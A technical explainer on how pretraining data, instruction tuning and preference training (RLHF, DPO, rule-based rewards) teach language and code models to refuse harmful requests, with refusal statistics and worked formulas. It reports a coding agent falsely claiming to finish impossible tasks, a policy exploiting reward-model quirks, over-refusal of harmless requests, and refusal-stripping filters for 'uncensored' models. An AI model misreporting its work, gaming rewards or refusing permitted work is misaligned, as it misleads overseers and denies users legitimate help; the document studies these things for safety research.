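To see what each step contributed, the researchers pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different data. They then instruction-tuned each model with safety data and finally trained it on harmless maths problems, which often weakens refusals. The figures below show the share of harmful requests that succeeded after all this training, so they are not refusal or compliance rates for base models.

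| Pretraining data | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safe text plus rewritten passages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus articles about ethics | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning tokens | about 8% |

Filtering alone made the model less safe, which the researchers suggest is because a model that has never seen harmful text can't learn how to respond to it. The timing of the warning token also mattered. When they used it only during instruction tuning, about 30% of attacks succeeded.

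The effect on harmless requests is less clear. The paper's introduction mentions a modest increase in false refusals, but its results section reports no apparent negative effect on responses to 300 harmless requests that sounded harmful.

O'Brien and colleagues ran tougher tests on two of these models, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They deliberately tried to break the models' safety training, rather than weakening it with maths data. The filtered model resisted harmful fine-tuning only slightly better, and it was substantially easier to mislead with a prompt full of examples of compliance.

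This seems to contradict their success with biology, but they offer a plausible explanation. Dangerous scientific knowledge consists of precise facts that appear in relatively few documents, so removing those documents leaves a gap in the model's knowledge. Being rude or attempting to comply with a harmful request doesn't depend on any particular fact, so a model can pick up these tendencies from almost anywhere in its training data.

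### Adding texts about well-behaved AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Adding synthetic documents about misbehaving AI made the models behave worse, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

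This fits the view that a base model predicts documents, since the added texts change what the model predicts an assistant will do. The result also makes it more plausible that chatbot transcripts influence refusals in recent base models, although misalignment is broader than compliance with harmful requests. The method may have little effect on a prompt that doesn't involve an assistant, such as a code comment above an empty function.

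### Would these methods work for code?

Filtering dangerous knowledge out of pretraining data looks harder for code than for biology, because malicious programs consist largely of ordinary parts. Ransomware finds files, encrypts them and displays a message, and backup software does much the same. A filter could remove the source code of known malware and detailed instructions for exploiting particular flaws, but if it also removed file handling or encryption, the resulting code model wouldn't be useful.

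Defenders often need the knowledge that remains distinctive. A programmer who asks a model to find a memory error benefits if the model was trained on material about how attackers exploit such errors. O'Brien and colleagues' stricter filter removed about 900 times as large a share of documents as BigCode's virus scan did. A security filter that broad would probably remove much of the material on fixing vulnerabilities along with the material on exploiting them.

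Coding assistants also read project files, documentation and search results as they work, which is close to the open-book setting in which filtering failed. A model that was not trained on a particular exploit could still adapt it from a page the user pastes in.

Rewriting and tagging avoid some of this loss because they keep the subject in the data. A developer could turn a malware listing into a lesson on detecting the malware, or mark the listing with a warning token. But the lesson would still teach much of the technique, and anyone who downloads the model can generate text without the search procedure that avoids the token.

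Refusal dialogues and texts about well-behaved AI seem the easiest data to add to a code model's training without making it worse at security work. They would probably affect chat-format requests most. To influence autocomplete, developers might need to add source files that contain refusals, such as a file where one comment asks for a keylogger and the next declines to write it. Real repositories contain very few such files.

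## Instruction tuning without safety examples

If instruction tuning includes no example refusals, the model learns to answer requests without learning which ones to decline. Such a model can be more dangerous than its base model, even if it refuses just as often, because its answers are much better.

### Why better answers mean more risk

Instruction tuning makes an assistant dialogue by far the most likely kind of document for the model to continue. It also makes the assistant in that dialogue more likely to comply with a harmful request, because the assistant in a typical set of instruction examples does what the user wants nearly every time, while people in ordinary web text sometimes decline such requests.

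In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tuned LLaMA 7B, a general-purpose base model, on 20,000 requests from Alpaca, a public dataset whose answers come from OpenAI models. They then gave it malicious instructions, such as a request for illegal ways to make money, and judged 44 of the first 50 answers unsafe. When the researchers asked the model whether it agreed with a hateful claim, it tended to give a safe answer, but when they told it to argue for the claim, it often did.

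It is less clear whether this kind of tuning makes a model refuse less often. Kissane and colleagues found that LLaMA 7B refused about half of harmful requests before any tuning, so 44 unsafe answers out of 50 after tuning looks like a large fall in refusals, although the prompts and scoring differed. Results for a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, suggest no such fall. Du and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 21% for the base model. An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, tuned the same base model on three general instruction datasets without adding safety examples, and the tuned models refused between 22% and 38% of harmful requests.

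Tuning changed the quality of the answers far more. An and colleagues had people rate answers to 805 ordinary requests. The raters found about 5% of the untuned Llama model's answers acceptable, compared with 93% after tuning on LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples.

A rough calculation combines refusal rates with answer quality. If the base model refuses 21% of harmful requests and 5% of its other answers are usable, an attacker gets a usable answer about 4% of the time (0.79 × 0.05). The LIMA-tuned model refused 26%, and if 93% of its other answers are usable, the attacker succeeds about 69% of the time (0.74 × 0.93). These figures are only illustrative, since the quality ratings come from harmless requests and the refusal rates come from different sets of prompts. A skilled attacker could also narrow the gap by giving the base model a better prompt, but instruction tuning makes that skill unnecessary.

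### The StarChat series

Hugging Face's three StarChat models show how much the choice of training data can vary within one series of coding assistants.

| Model | Base model | Instruction data | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarChat Alpha | StarCoderBase | English OpenAssistant dialogues | none |
| StarChat-β | StarCoderPlus | "uncensored" OpenAssistant dialogues | none |
| StarChat2 | StarCoder2-15B | synthetic chat, code, maths and reasoning data | UltraFeedback and Orca pairs |

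OpenAssistant is a collection of conversations in which volunteers took turns playing the user and the assistant. Hugging Face kept about 21,000 English dialogues for Alpha, and its displayed example is a debate about whether a society could exist without law. The collection was therefore useful mainly for teaching a coding assistant to hold a conversation. Tuning took around 45 minutes on eight data-centre processors.

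Alpha's training data probably included some refusals. Bianchi and colleagues also tested Guanaco, a general-purpose model tuned on part of the OpenAssistant collection, and judged 24 of its 50 answers unsafe, compared with 44 for the Alpaca-tuned LLaMA. They concluded that OpenAssistant must contain some safety data. Guanaco still often warned that something might be illegal and then suggested ways to do it.

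For StarChat-β, Hugging Face deliberately removed this accidental safety training. It filtered the OpenAssistant data with a recipe that others had applied to ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Models tuned on ShareGPT pick up some of ChatGPT's refusals, which gave people who wanted a chatbot without them a reason to build such filters. These filters usually drop dialogues that contain stock phrases such as "as an AI language model".

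A filter like this removes refusals but may leave in the harmful requests that were answered. Suppose a dataset contains 100 harmful requests, of which the volunteers answered 60 and refused 40. If the filter removes 35 of the refusals, the share of harmful requests with a compliant answer rises from 60% to 92%. The earlier example showed the opposite effect, where filtering out helpful forum threads increased the share of refusals.

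Hugging Face reports that the filtering raised StarChat-β's score on a public leaderboard of general tests and made it more helpful at coding. It also warns that the model is "likely to generate problematic text when prompted to do so" and recommends it only for education and research. The model card has no scores for the filtered and unfiltered versions, so it is unclear how large the coding gain was or whether it came from fewer false refusals.

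Hugging Face names no safety dataset among the training data for StarChat2. After the DPO stage, DPO's implicit reward was higher for the better answer in 77% of held-out pairs, but this is not evidence about how the model handles harmful requests unless the pairs include some.

Hugging Face doesn't report a rate of harmful answers on any of the three StarChat model cards. It tested StarChat-α on science questions, common sense, general knowledge and popular misconceptions, and StarChat2 on conversation, following instructions and writing Python. Its warnings are reasonable predictions from the training data, but a user can't learn from them how often StarChat-β complies with harmful requests.

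### The same method with different data

Du and colleagues' instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B refused 99% of harmful prompts. An and colleagues gave the same base model the same kind of training, and their versions refused 22% to 38%. The prompts differed, but hardly enough to explain the gap. Du and colleagues' training data presumably included refusals. The label "instruction-tuned" is therefore a poor predictor of how a model will respond to a harmful request.

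The same is true of RLHF, as OpenAI found with InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI describes tuning its base model GPT-3 on example answers and then applying RLHF, with about 40 contractors supplying the examples and comparisons. The researchers tested the result on sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, with three kinds of instruction in front:

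- With an instruction to be polite and respectful, InstructGPT wrote less toxic text than GPT-3.
- With no instruction, the two were about equally toxic.
- With an instruction to be as biased and offensive as possible, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3.

Unlike GPT-3, InstructGPT had learned to follow instructions, and this made it better at being polite and better at being offensive.

During training, OpenAI had contractors put helpfulness to the user first when it conflicted with avoiding harm, but in the final evaluations it asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The researchers wrote that they had not yet trained the model to refuse because the harm in a text depends on its use. For example, a company might want offensive sentences to train a filter that detects them. They also wrote that the same techniques could teach a model to refuse and that they planned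 to try this.

These results come from early 2022 and no longer describe OpenAI's models. *DecodingTrust* (2023) reported that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 occasionally declined toxic tasks, citing OpenAI's content policy. RLHF teaches a model to refuse only if the people comparing answers prefer refusals. The InstructGPT result is still a useful warning about the phrase "not aligned with techniques like RLHF", which can suggest that RLHF alone would have solved the problem.

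(The instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, without RLHF, was the least toxic of all according to human raters. But its text also followed on least well from the prompt, and the researchers suspected very short or degenerate answers. It would be a mistake to read this as evidence that instruction tuning alone is safer.)

Models can also learn the wrong response from data that is only roughly about safety. Bianchi and colleagues examined MPT-7B-Chat, a general-purpose model whose tuning data included dialogues that Anthropic had collected to train reward models. In some of these dialogues, the assistant responds to a harmful question with confusion instead of refusing. The tuned model often did the same, saying it didn't understand the question. On a harm scale from 0 to 4, its answers to malicious instructions averaged 1.65, compared with 1.22 for a LLaMA model tuned on Alpaca and 500 proper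 safety examples.

### How few safety examples it takes

To make those safety examples, Bianchi and colleagues took 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers from an AI system. They had GPT-3.5 write safe responses, mostly refusals, and turn the questions into instructions. They then added between 100 and 2,000 of these examples to the 20,000 from Alpaca.

Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially. The models still did about as well on general tests. For example, accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, was 77.2% without safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000. However, with 2,000 safety examples, the model was overly cautious in responding to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that sounded harmful, such as a question about where to shoot a photo.

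An and colleagues repeated the experiment on newer models and with less data. They added safety examples from the same source to 1,000 ordinary ones. The table shows the share of harmful requests that Llama 3.1 8B refused after tuning, with its false refusal rate in brackets.

| Ordinary examples from | No safety examples | 100 added | 500 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 38% (9%) | 82% (22%) | 91% (34%) |
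| Dolly | 22% (6%) | 87% (17%) | 92% (19%) |
| LIMA | 26% (6%) | 72% (12%) | 77% (13%) |

Across the four general-purpose base models in the study, refusal rates ranged from 13% to 41% without added safety examples and from 55% to 89% with 100. Most of the increase usually came from those first 100 examples. Using 500 instead of 100 raised the refusal rate by at most 14 percentage points.

An and colleagues suggest that 100 examples are enough because a base model can already tell what a request is asking for, so tuning mainly has to establish what kind of response to give. They tested this by training a model only on answers, without the requests. Some of the answers were refusals that explained what was wrong with the missing request. Llama 3.1 8B, tuned this way on LIMA's answers and 500 refusals, refused 85% of harmful requests and 29% of harmless ones that sounded harmful. It must have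 used what it learned in pretraining to match the refusals to requests.

The result was weaker for some models. With the same training, Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, refused only 35% of harmful requests, and Mistral 7B refused 41%. Both refused 69% when the training data included the requests. Pretraining seems to supply much of the ability to recognise a harmful request, but paired examples still help, especially with some models.

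### A released model that seldom refuses

Some models that companies release for general use behave as if they had little safety training. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tested four instruction-tuned models on two sets of plainly harmful requests, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with 69% of the AdvBench requests and 78% of the MaliciousInstruct requests. The other three models, from Meta, Google and Alibaba's Qwen team, complied with 3% to 25%.

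Mistral hasn't disclosed how it trained the model, so the cause is unknown. The rates are close to those of the Mistral models that An and colleagues tuned without added safety examples, which complied with 74% to 89% of AdvBench prompts and 81% to 93% of MaliciousInstruct prompts. The simplest explanation would be that the training data lacked refusals.

The same Mistral base model can learn to refuse. When Kim and Kim tuned it on 1,024 Alpaca examples and 256 safety examples, compliance on the two sets of harmful prompts fell to between 0% and 8%, depending on how they worded the refusals. The version with ordinary refusals still complied with 21% of the prompts in HarmBench and 20% in SORRY-Bench, two broader tests that include disguised and unusual requests. A few hundred safety examples can teach a model to refuse openly harmful requests, but attackers can still get many requests answered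 by rephrasing them.

### How the wording of refusals matters

Kim and Kim mainly wanted to know why safety examples cause false refusals. A typical refusal in the training data consists of an apology ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and a reason. Kim and Kim trained models on different combinations of these. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B. Each entry in the harmful column gives the figure for AdvBench first, then the one for MaliciousInstruct. The harmless column also covers two sets of requests, which sound harmful but aren't.

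| Content of the 256 safety examples | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Apology, then reason | 2%, 2% | 39%, 41% |
| Apology only | 3%, 2% | 48%, 44% |
| Reason only | 2%, 6% | 71%, 60% |
| Reason only, naming the requested act | 4%, 5% | 80%, 72% |

Dropping the apology made the model answer many more harmless requests but also made it slightly less safe. The researchers counted evasive answers to harmless requests as refusals, which makes these false refusal rates look worse than An and colleagues'. Using 2,048 apologies instead of 256 didn't help. The model answered only 16% and 20% of the harmless requests, and its compliance with harmful ones had already been close to zero.

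Kim and Kim's explanation is that a model easily learns to link a fixed opening to a single alarming word. In one experiment, they added the apology only to the roughly 51 training examples whose request contained a particular word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless "shoot" questions, down from 88%, with almost no change for "drug", "kill" or "steal". The share of harmless questions about "money" that it answered also fell, from 60% to 42%, which the explanation doesn't cover.

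This matters for code because programming questions often use words like "kill", "execute" and "attack". Kim and Kim tested a model without any tuning by putting sample dialogues before the question "How can I kill a Python process?" The model refused when the samples included apologies, but explained how to use the "kill" command when they included only reasons. If the refusals in OpenAssistant had a similar effect on programming questions, this could partly explain why StarChat-β became more helpful after Hugging Face removed them. Rewriting the refusals might have achieved some of the same gain while weakening safety less.

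### Instruction data for code

The studies of small safety datasets all used general-purpose models and ordinary requests. A code instruction dataset consists largely of requests for functions, explanations and bug fixes, nearly all of which a model should help with. StarChat2's training mix, for example, has no named safety component. It is reasonable to expect a base model tuned on such data to comply often with harmful requests, as the general models did, but Hugging Face's tests don't measure this.

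A developer can also start from a chat model that refuses harmful requests and tune it on harmless data. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers 105 tuned versions of seven chat models. Some of these versions had weaker refusals than the originals, even though a simple classifier could still detect from the model's internal activity that a request was harmful. So a coding assistant may lose some of its safety training even if no one removed refusals from its tuning data.

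Specialised tuning doesn't always have this effect. *MiST* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model for cybersecurity work, trained partly on synthetic dialogues, questions and educational material. In a preliminary test using requests for help with cyberattacks, its instruction-tuned and DPO versions both gave safe responses more often than the baseline, Qwen3-8B. The educational material may have included cautions or refusals, which would fit the pattern in the other studies.

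Adding a few hundred safety examples to a code dataset would take little effort, but their format could limit their effect. Bianchi and colleagues found that a model trained on safety examples written as questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied with harmful instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house") more often than one trained on safety examples written as instructions. A code comment is even less like a chat question than an instruction is, so refusals learned in conversation may not carry over to autocomplete.

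## How preference training teaches a model to refuse

The mathematics of preference training shows how much judgements in favour of refusal should change a model's answers. It also shows why a code model can be trained extensively on code quality without learning to refuse anything.

### From a judgement to a reward

Suppose a user asks an instruction-tuned code model for a program that copies the passwords saved in a flatmate's browser. The developers sample two answers. One is a working script, and the other reads, "I can't help you take her passwords, but I can show you how to export your own." A judge, either a person or another model, picks the refusal.

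Pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer are useful for teaching refusal, but they can be rare. If the model refuses a request for a password stealer 5% of the time, only about one pair in ten is of this kind (2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5%). In nearly all the others, both answers comply, and the judge has to choose between them. Adding a few example refusals during instruction tuning makes the useful pairs much more common.

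A reward model turns many such choices into a score r(x, y) for each answer y to a prompt x. It usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that is closely related to chess ratings:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), so only the difference between the two scores matters. If the scores are equal, judges would prefer each answer half the time. They would prefer the higher-scoring answer 88% of the time with a gap of 2, and 98% of the time with a gap of 4.

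Developers often build the reward model from the instruction-tuned model by adding a layer that outputs a single number, according to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023). They then train the reward model to minimise the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the answer the judge preferred and y_l is the one it rejected.

### How far the model moves

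Reinforcement learning now adjusts the language model to earn a high reward without moving too far from where it started. It maximises

average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy from before this stage. The KL divergence is the average of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over answers that the new model writes. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they drift apart. The setting β determines how much the drift costs.

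The penalty is there because a reward model is only reliable on text similar to what its judges saw. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this problem using Anthropic's general-purpose models in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one reward model to train a language model and the other to check it. The two reward models' scores agreed early in training. Later, the first model's scores kept rising and the second's didn't keep up, a sign that the language model was exploiting quirks of the reward model it was trained on.

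The objective has an exact solution. For a given prompt it can be rewritten as

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*), where π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training can't change the first term, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best possible model is π*. Training therefore multiplies the old probability of each answer by exp(reward / β) and then rescales.

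The model that refuses the password request 5% of the time starts with refusal odds of 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053. For simplicity, this example assumes that all refusals earn one reward and all compliant answers earn another. If the reward for refusing is higher by 4 and β = 1, training multiplies the odds by e⁴, about 54.6, which gives odds of 2.87 and a refusal rate of 74%.

| Reward gap in favour of refusal | β | Refusal rate at the optimum |
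|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 74% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 99% |
| 0 | any | 5% |
| −2 | 1 | 0.7% |

At β = 1, the model refuses only 74% of the time, even though 98% of judgements favour refusal, because going up to 99% would add 0.99 to the average reward but 1.25 to the penalty for drift. Halving β halves that penalty, and the model then refuses almost every time.

The refusal rate after training also depends on the rate before training. With the same gap of 4 and β = 1, a model that initially refused 0.1% of the time would reach only 5%.

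These figures describe the optimum, and developers usually stop training before reaching it. Bai and colleagues set their equivalent of β to 0.001, so small that they thought the penalty might be unnecessary. With that value, a gap of 4 would make refusal almost certain at the optimum. In practice, the length of training and the quality of the reward model probably influenced the result more than β did.

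### DPO without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues observed that the formula for the optimum can also be solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is very hard to compute because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. Putting the model in training in place of π* gives the DPO loss for one pair:

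L_DPO = −log σ(β log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

The developers need only the preference pairs and a frozen copy of the model. Each β log ratio acts as an implicit reward, and Hugging Face reported these rewards for StarChat2.

This method gives the same result for the password example. Before training, both ratios are 1, so the gap in implicit reward is 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. When the refusal rate reaches 74%, refusals are 14.8 times as likely as before training and compliant answers are 0.27 times as likely. With β = 1, the implicit rewards are 2.7 and −1.3, so the gap is 4, the same as in the reward model.

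How strongly a pair affects the model also depends on this gap. The pair's weight is 0.5 at the start and about 0.02 once the gap reaches 4, so pairs the model already ranks correctly have little further effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting can make a model degenerate.

DPO has its own weakness. Its loss depends only on the difference between the two log ratios, so the loss can fall while the refusal becomes less likely, as long as the harmful answer loses probability faster. The lost probability moves to other text, possibly text that no judge has evaluated. This may be why the answers of the Hausa model described earlier became incoherent after DPO.

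### Why better code and passing tests don't teach refusal

Judges of code quality would compare two versions of the password stealer and prefer the one with clearer names and better error handling. Their choices contain no information about refusals. If the reward model scores refusals and compliant answers equally, training improves the password stealer's code and the refusal rate stays at 5%.

It is optimistic to assume that refusals and compliant answers score equally, because a judge who rewards helpfulness favours the answer that does what the user asked. If refusals scored 2 points lower, training would cut them from 5% to 0.7% of responses. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained only on judgements of helpfulness did significantly worse than chance at picking the less harmful of two answers. Language models they trained for helpfulness alone were also far easier to provoke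 into harmful answers than those trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

Rewards from unit tests create the same problem more mechanically. A refusal contains no program, so it fails every test. If the password request were a training task with unit tests, a working script would score 1 and a refusal 0. With β = 0.5, this difference in reward would also cut refusals to 0.7%.

Developers are unlikely to write tests for a password stealer, so the tasks in test-based training are probably all harmless, and no reward bears directly on the harmful request. The formula then predicts no change, but it treats each prompt separately, while a real model uses the same weights for all of them. Training on thousands of tasks where trying always earns more reward than declining could plausibly make the model more willing to comply in general.

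OpenAI ran into a related problem with codex-1, a version of o3 trained with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) reports that the coding agent often claimed to have completed impossible tasks. OpenAI added a penalty for reporting results that didn't match the model's actions and a reward for admitting that something was missing. The share of artificial test cases in which the agent correctly admitted failure rose from 15% to 85%. Admitting failure is different from refusing a harmful request, but this case shows that training a model to pass tests may not teach it when to say no.

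Preferences for secure code differ from preferences for refusing harmful requests, since a password stealer can be free of security flaws. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of code models, warns that heavy penalties for any possible vulnerability might even make a model refuse to write useful code.

An automatic check can teach a model to refuse if it rewards refusals. *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards an agent for refusing a malicious prompt immediately, without using any external tool. It trains a classifier to recognise refusals, since running code can't determine whether a response is one. *AlphaAlign* (2025) uses reinforcement learning with automatic checks to train general-purpose models to reason about safety before refusing harmful prompts or answering harmless ones. Someone still has to decide which training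 prompts are harmful, but no longer has to judge the answers.

### Where the safety signal comes from

#### Human labels

Bai and colleagues collected 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness in their core dataset. For the harmlessness set, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful of two replies at each turn. The researchers trained the reward model to score the other reply higher.

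Collecting the model's worst replies showed how badly it could behave, but the data contained few examples of an excellent reply to a harmful request. The model therefore easily learned to say "I can't answer that" but had difficulty learning anything better. Some early models were so cautious that they recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers partly fixed this by using more helpfulness prompts in the reinforcement learning, and they recommended that others collect the best replies instead of the worst.

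Human judgements are also noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. For example, if judges preferred the refusal over the password script in 63% of comparisons, the reward gap would be 0.53, and at β = 1 the refusal rate would rise from 5% to 8%.

Responses are harder to judge when they contain code. Bai and colleagues never asked the crowdworkers to probe the models' coding abilities, and assumed that most crowdworkers had little coding expertise. Someone without that expertise can recognise a request for a password stealer, but may not notice that an innocently described backup script also sends the files to a stranger. The researchers applied the resulting RLHF to models tuned on Python, but measured only how well those models programmed.

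#### AI feedback and written principles

*Constitutional AI* (2022), also from Anthropic, replaces the human judge of harmlessness with a language model that follows written principles. The researchers started with a model they had trained by RLHF only to be helpful. They had it criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers according to a principle, then tuned it on the rewritten versions. A model then compared pairs of answers under the principles. Reinforcement learning used its choices as the preferences for harmlessness and human judgements as the preferences for helpfulness.

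For the password request, a principle might be "Choose the answer that gives less help to someone breaking into another person's accounts." Developers can revise a sentence like this much faster than they can relabel thousands of comparisons, but the judge model's consistent errors become part of the reward.

#### Rule-based rewards

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI gave the AI judge more specific instructions. They broke the desired behaviour into small rules, such as not being judgemental when refusing. A language model grades each answer against the rules, and the grades become part of the reward. The method needs only a small amount of human data.

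The method scored 97.1 on a measure that balances safety against usefulness, compared with 91.7 for a baseline that used human feedback. Mu and colleagues blame the baseline's problems partly on imprecise instructions to annotators, which can produce an overcautious or preachy model. The higher score may therefore come as much from a clear policy as from replacing people with a grader. The tests covered general safety behaviour, not malicious code in particular.

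#### Reasoning about a policy

In the methods above, the policy shapes the reward, but the model can answer without referring to the policy. OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains a model on the text of its safety specifications, then uses reinforcement learning to train it to apply them. Given the password request, the model might first reason that the passwords belong to someone else, that the policy forbids stealing credentials, and that helping the user export their own passwords would be fine.

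*PurpCode* (2025) adapts this approach to code models. It first trains the model to write out safety reasoning, using guidelines and prompt-specific hints, and then applies reinforcement learning to a larger set of tasks that reward both safety and usefulness. The paper argues that instruction tuning alone needs expensive example answers and handles unfamiliar situations badly, and that ordinary RLHF may not encourage reasoning that carries over to new cases. Such reasoning could plausibly help with code, where a small change of context can turn a security test into an attack.

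#### Copying an aligned model

The easiest method is to tune a model on answers written by another model that already refuses harmful prompts. Bianchi and colleagues got their safety examples from GPT-3.5 this way, and Meta reused Llama 2's safety data for the instruction-tuned version of Code Llama. This is instruction tuning, which, unlike preference training, makes the good answer more likely without showing the model the bad one. The tuned model also learns any false refusals in the first model's answers.

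Copying can also help a model keep the refusals it already has. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) studied safety-trained code models that were then tuned further on untrusted data, which can severely weaken their refusals. The researchers found that a model may favour a refusal at the start of its answer but not carry it through.

Their defence, SafeHold, keeps the probabilities of all possible tokens at the first position of the answer close to those of the original aligned model, much as a KL penalty would. It also trains the model on complete refusals, so the model learns how to continue after "I can't help with that". SafeHold reduced the loss of safety while preserving performance on harmless tasks. However, the company providing the tuning service has to apply it, so it offers no protection once someone has downloaded the model and can tune it themselves.

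No published test seems to compare all of these methods on the same code model. Developers also combine them, which makes it hard to tell which one produced a given refusal.

### What safety data for code contains

General safety data can also teach a model to refuse some harmful coding tasks. OpenAI reports that its existing policies and training data for ChatGPT, which cover requests such as how to make illegal drugs, also led to refusals of related coding tasks, such as building a website to sell the drugs. It still wrote a more detailed malware policy for codex-1 and created new training data to go with it.

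OpenAI's refusal training data consists of artificial prompts, code snippets and configurations of the agent's working environment, and includes edge cases and adversarial examples. The code and configurations matter because a coding agent often infers a task's purpose from the project rather than the request. For example, a request to "fix the upload function" is harmful if the project is a keylogger but not if it is a photo album. OpenAI trained the model to refuse some high-risk requests, to give only background or defensive information in response to others, and to handle dual-use tasks without refusing or hedging too much.

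After this training, codex-1 refused 97% of the cases in a large artificial malware test and 98% in a smaller set written by OpenAI's policy experts. OpenAI doesn't report refusal rates from before the malware training, so these figures don't show how much the new data increased refusals. It also doesn't report how often the model refused legitimate security work. In September 2025, OpenAI described the successor model, GPT-5-Codex, in almost the same way.

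OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) sets out the boundaries more clearly. The examples in this table are invented.

| Category | Example | Response the training aims for |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk dual use | A script that lists the open ports on the user's network | Full help |
| High-risk dual use | A working exploit for a well-protected mail server | The most helpful answer that leaves out the high-risk details |
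| Harmful action | A program that steals passwords from someone else's laptop | Refusal or de-escalation |

OpenAI calls the middle response a safe completion. For the mail server, the model might explain the type of flaw and how to patch it without writing the exploit.

Preference training can teach partial help the same way it teaches refusal. Suppose a model fully answers the exploit request 90% of the time, partially answers it 5% of the time and refuses it 5% of the time. If these responses earn rewards of 0, 4 and 2 and β is 1, the optimum is 23% full answers, 68% partial answers and 9% refusals. A judge who could only approve or reject refusals would not produce this result.

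The legitimate tasks in the data are as important as the harmful ones. If refusals won every comparison that contained the word "exploit", the reward model could learn to favour refusal whenever the word appeared. Kim and Kim's experiment with the word "shoot" suggests how easily this can happen. A pair in which a full answer about port scanning beats a refusal teaches the model not to refuse legitimate requests of that kind.

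OpenAI has since trained GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model released in September, so that the company can make the model's refusals more conservative for users flagged as potentially high-risk (*Safety overview*, 2026). OpenAI doesn't explain the training method. In the formula, the flag could be part of the prompt x. Judges or rules would then favour refusing an exploit request when the flag is present and answering more fully when it is absent.

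The boundary also changes with the model's abilities. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the widely available version of Astra will review and patch code but refuses to create proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a flaw is real. Defenders also use such exploits, and OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers greater access.

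In one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune adds that Astra may refuse legitimate security work, such as finding and patching a flaw. OpenAI reports that Astra unnecessarily refuses fewer harmless requests than Sol, but this claim is about requests in general and may not hold for security work.

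### What developers leave out

OpenAI's cards for its coding models describe their safety data in unusual detail, but the codex-1 card doesn't give the number of safety examples or explain how OpenAI balanced safety training against the rewards for passing tests, so outsiders can't put real numbers into the formulas above.

Anthropic discloses less in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two general-purpose models with the same weights and different safeguards. Only one short passage covers training after pretraining. According to the card, the aim was an assistant whose behaviour matches the values in Claude's constitution, a document describing how Claude should act, and Anthropic hires crowdworkers to choose between answers, evaluate safety and do adversarial testing. The passage doesn't mention safety data for code or name a training algorithm. The July card for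 Claude Opus 5 has nearly identical wording, and *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, lists the training data and methods of the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as undisclosed.

Anthropic does publish results that reflect the training fairly directly. It gave the models 61 malicious and 61 legitimate or dual-use requests in Claude Code, its coding agent, ten times each and without the extra safeguards that it may add in production. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the malicious requests and helped with 98.4% of the others. Opus 5 refused fewer malicious requests, 83.6%, and helped with 99.7% of the rest. Both models kept the two kinds of request well apart, which a reward for refusal alone would not have taught them. (The agent's standard instructions were also in place, so training may not deserve all the credit.)

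Anthropic also makes a "helpful-only" version of its models without any safeguards, which it uses in some tests of dangerous abilities. If Anthropic published how both that version and the final model respond to harmful requests, readers could see much more clearly what the safety training changed.

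## Toxicity, false refusals and coding scores before and after alignment

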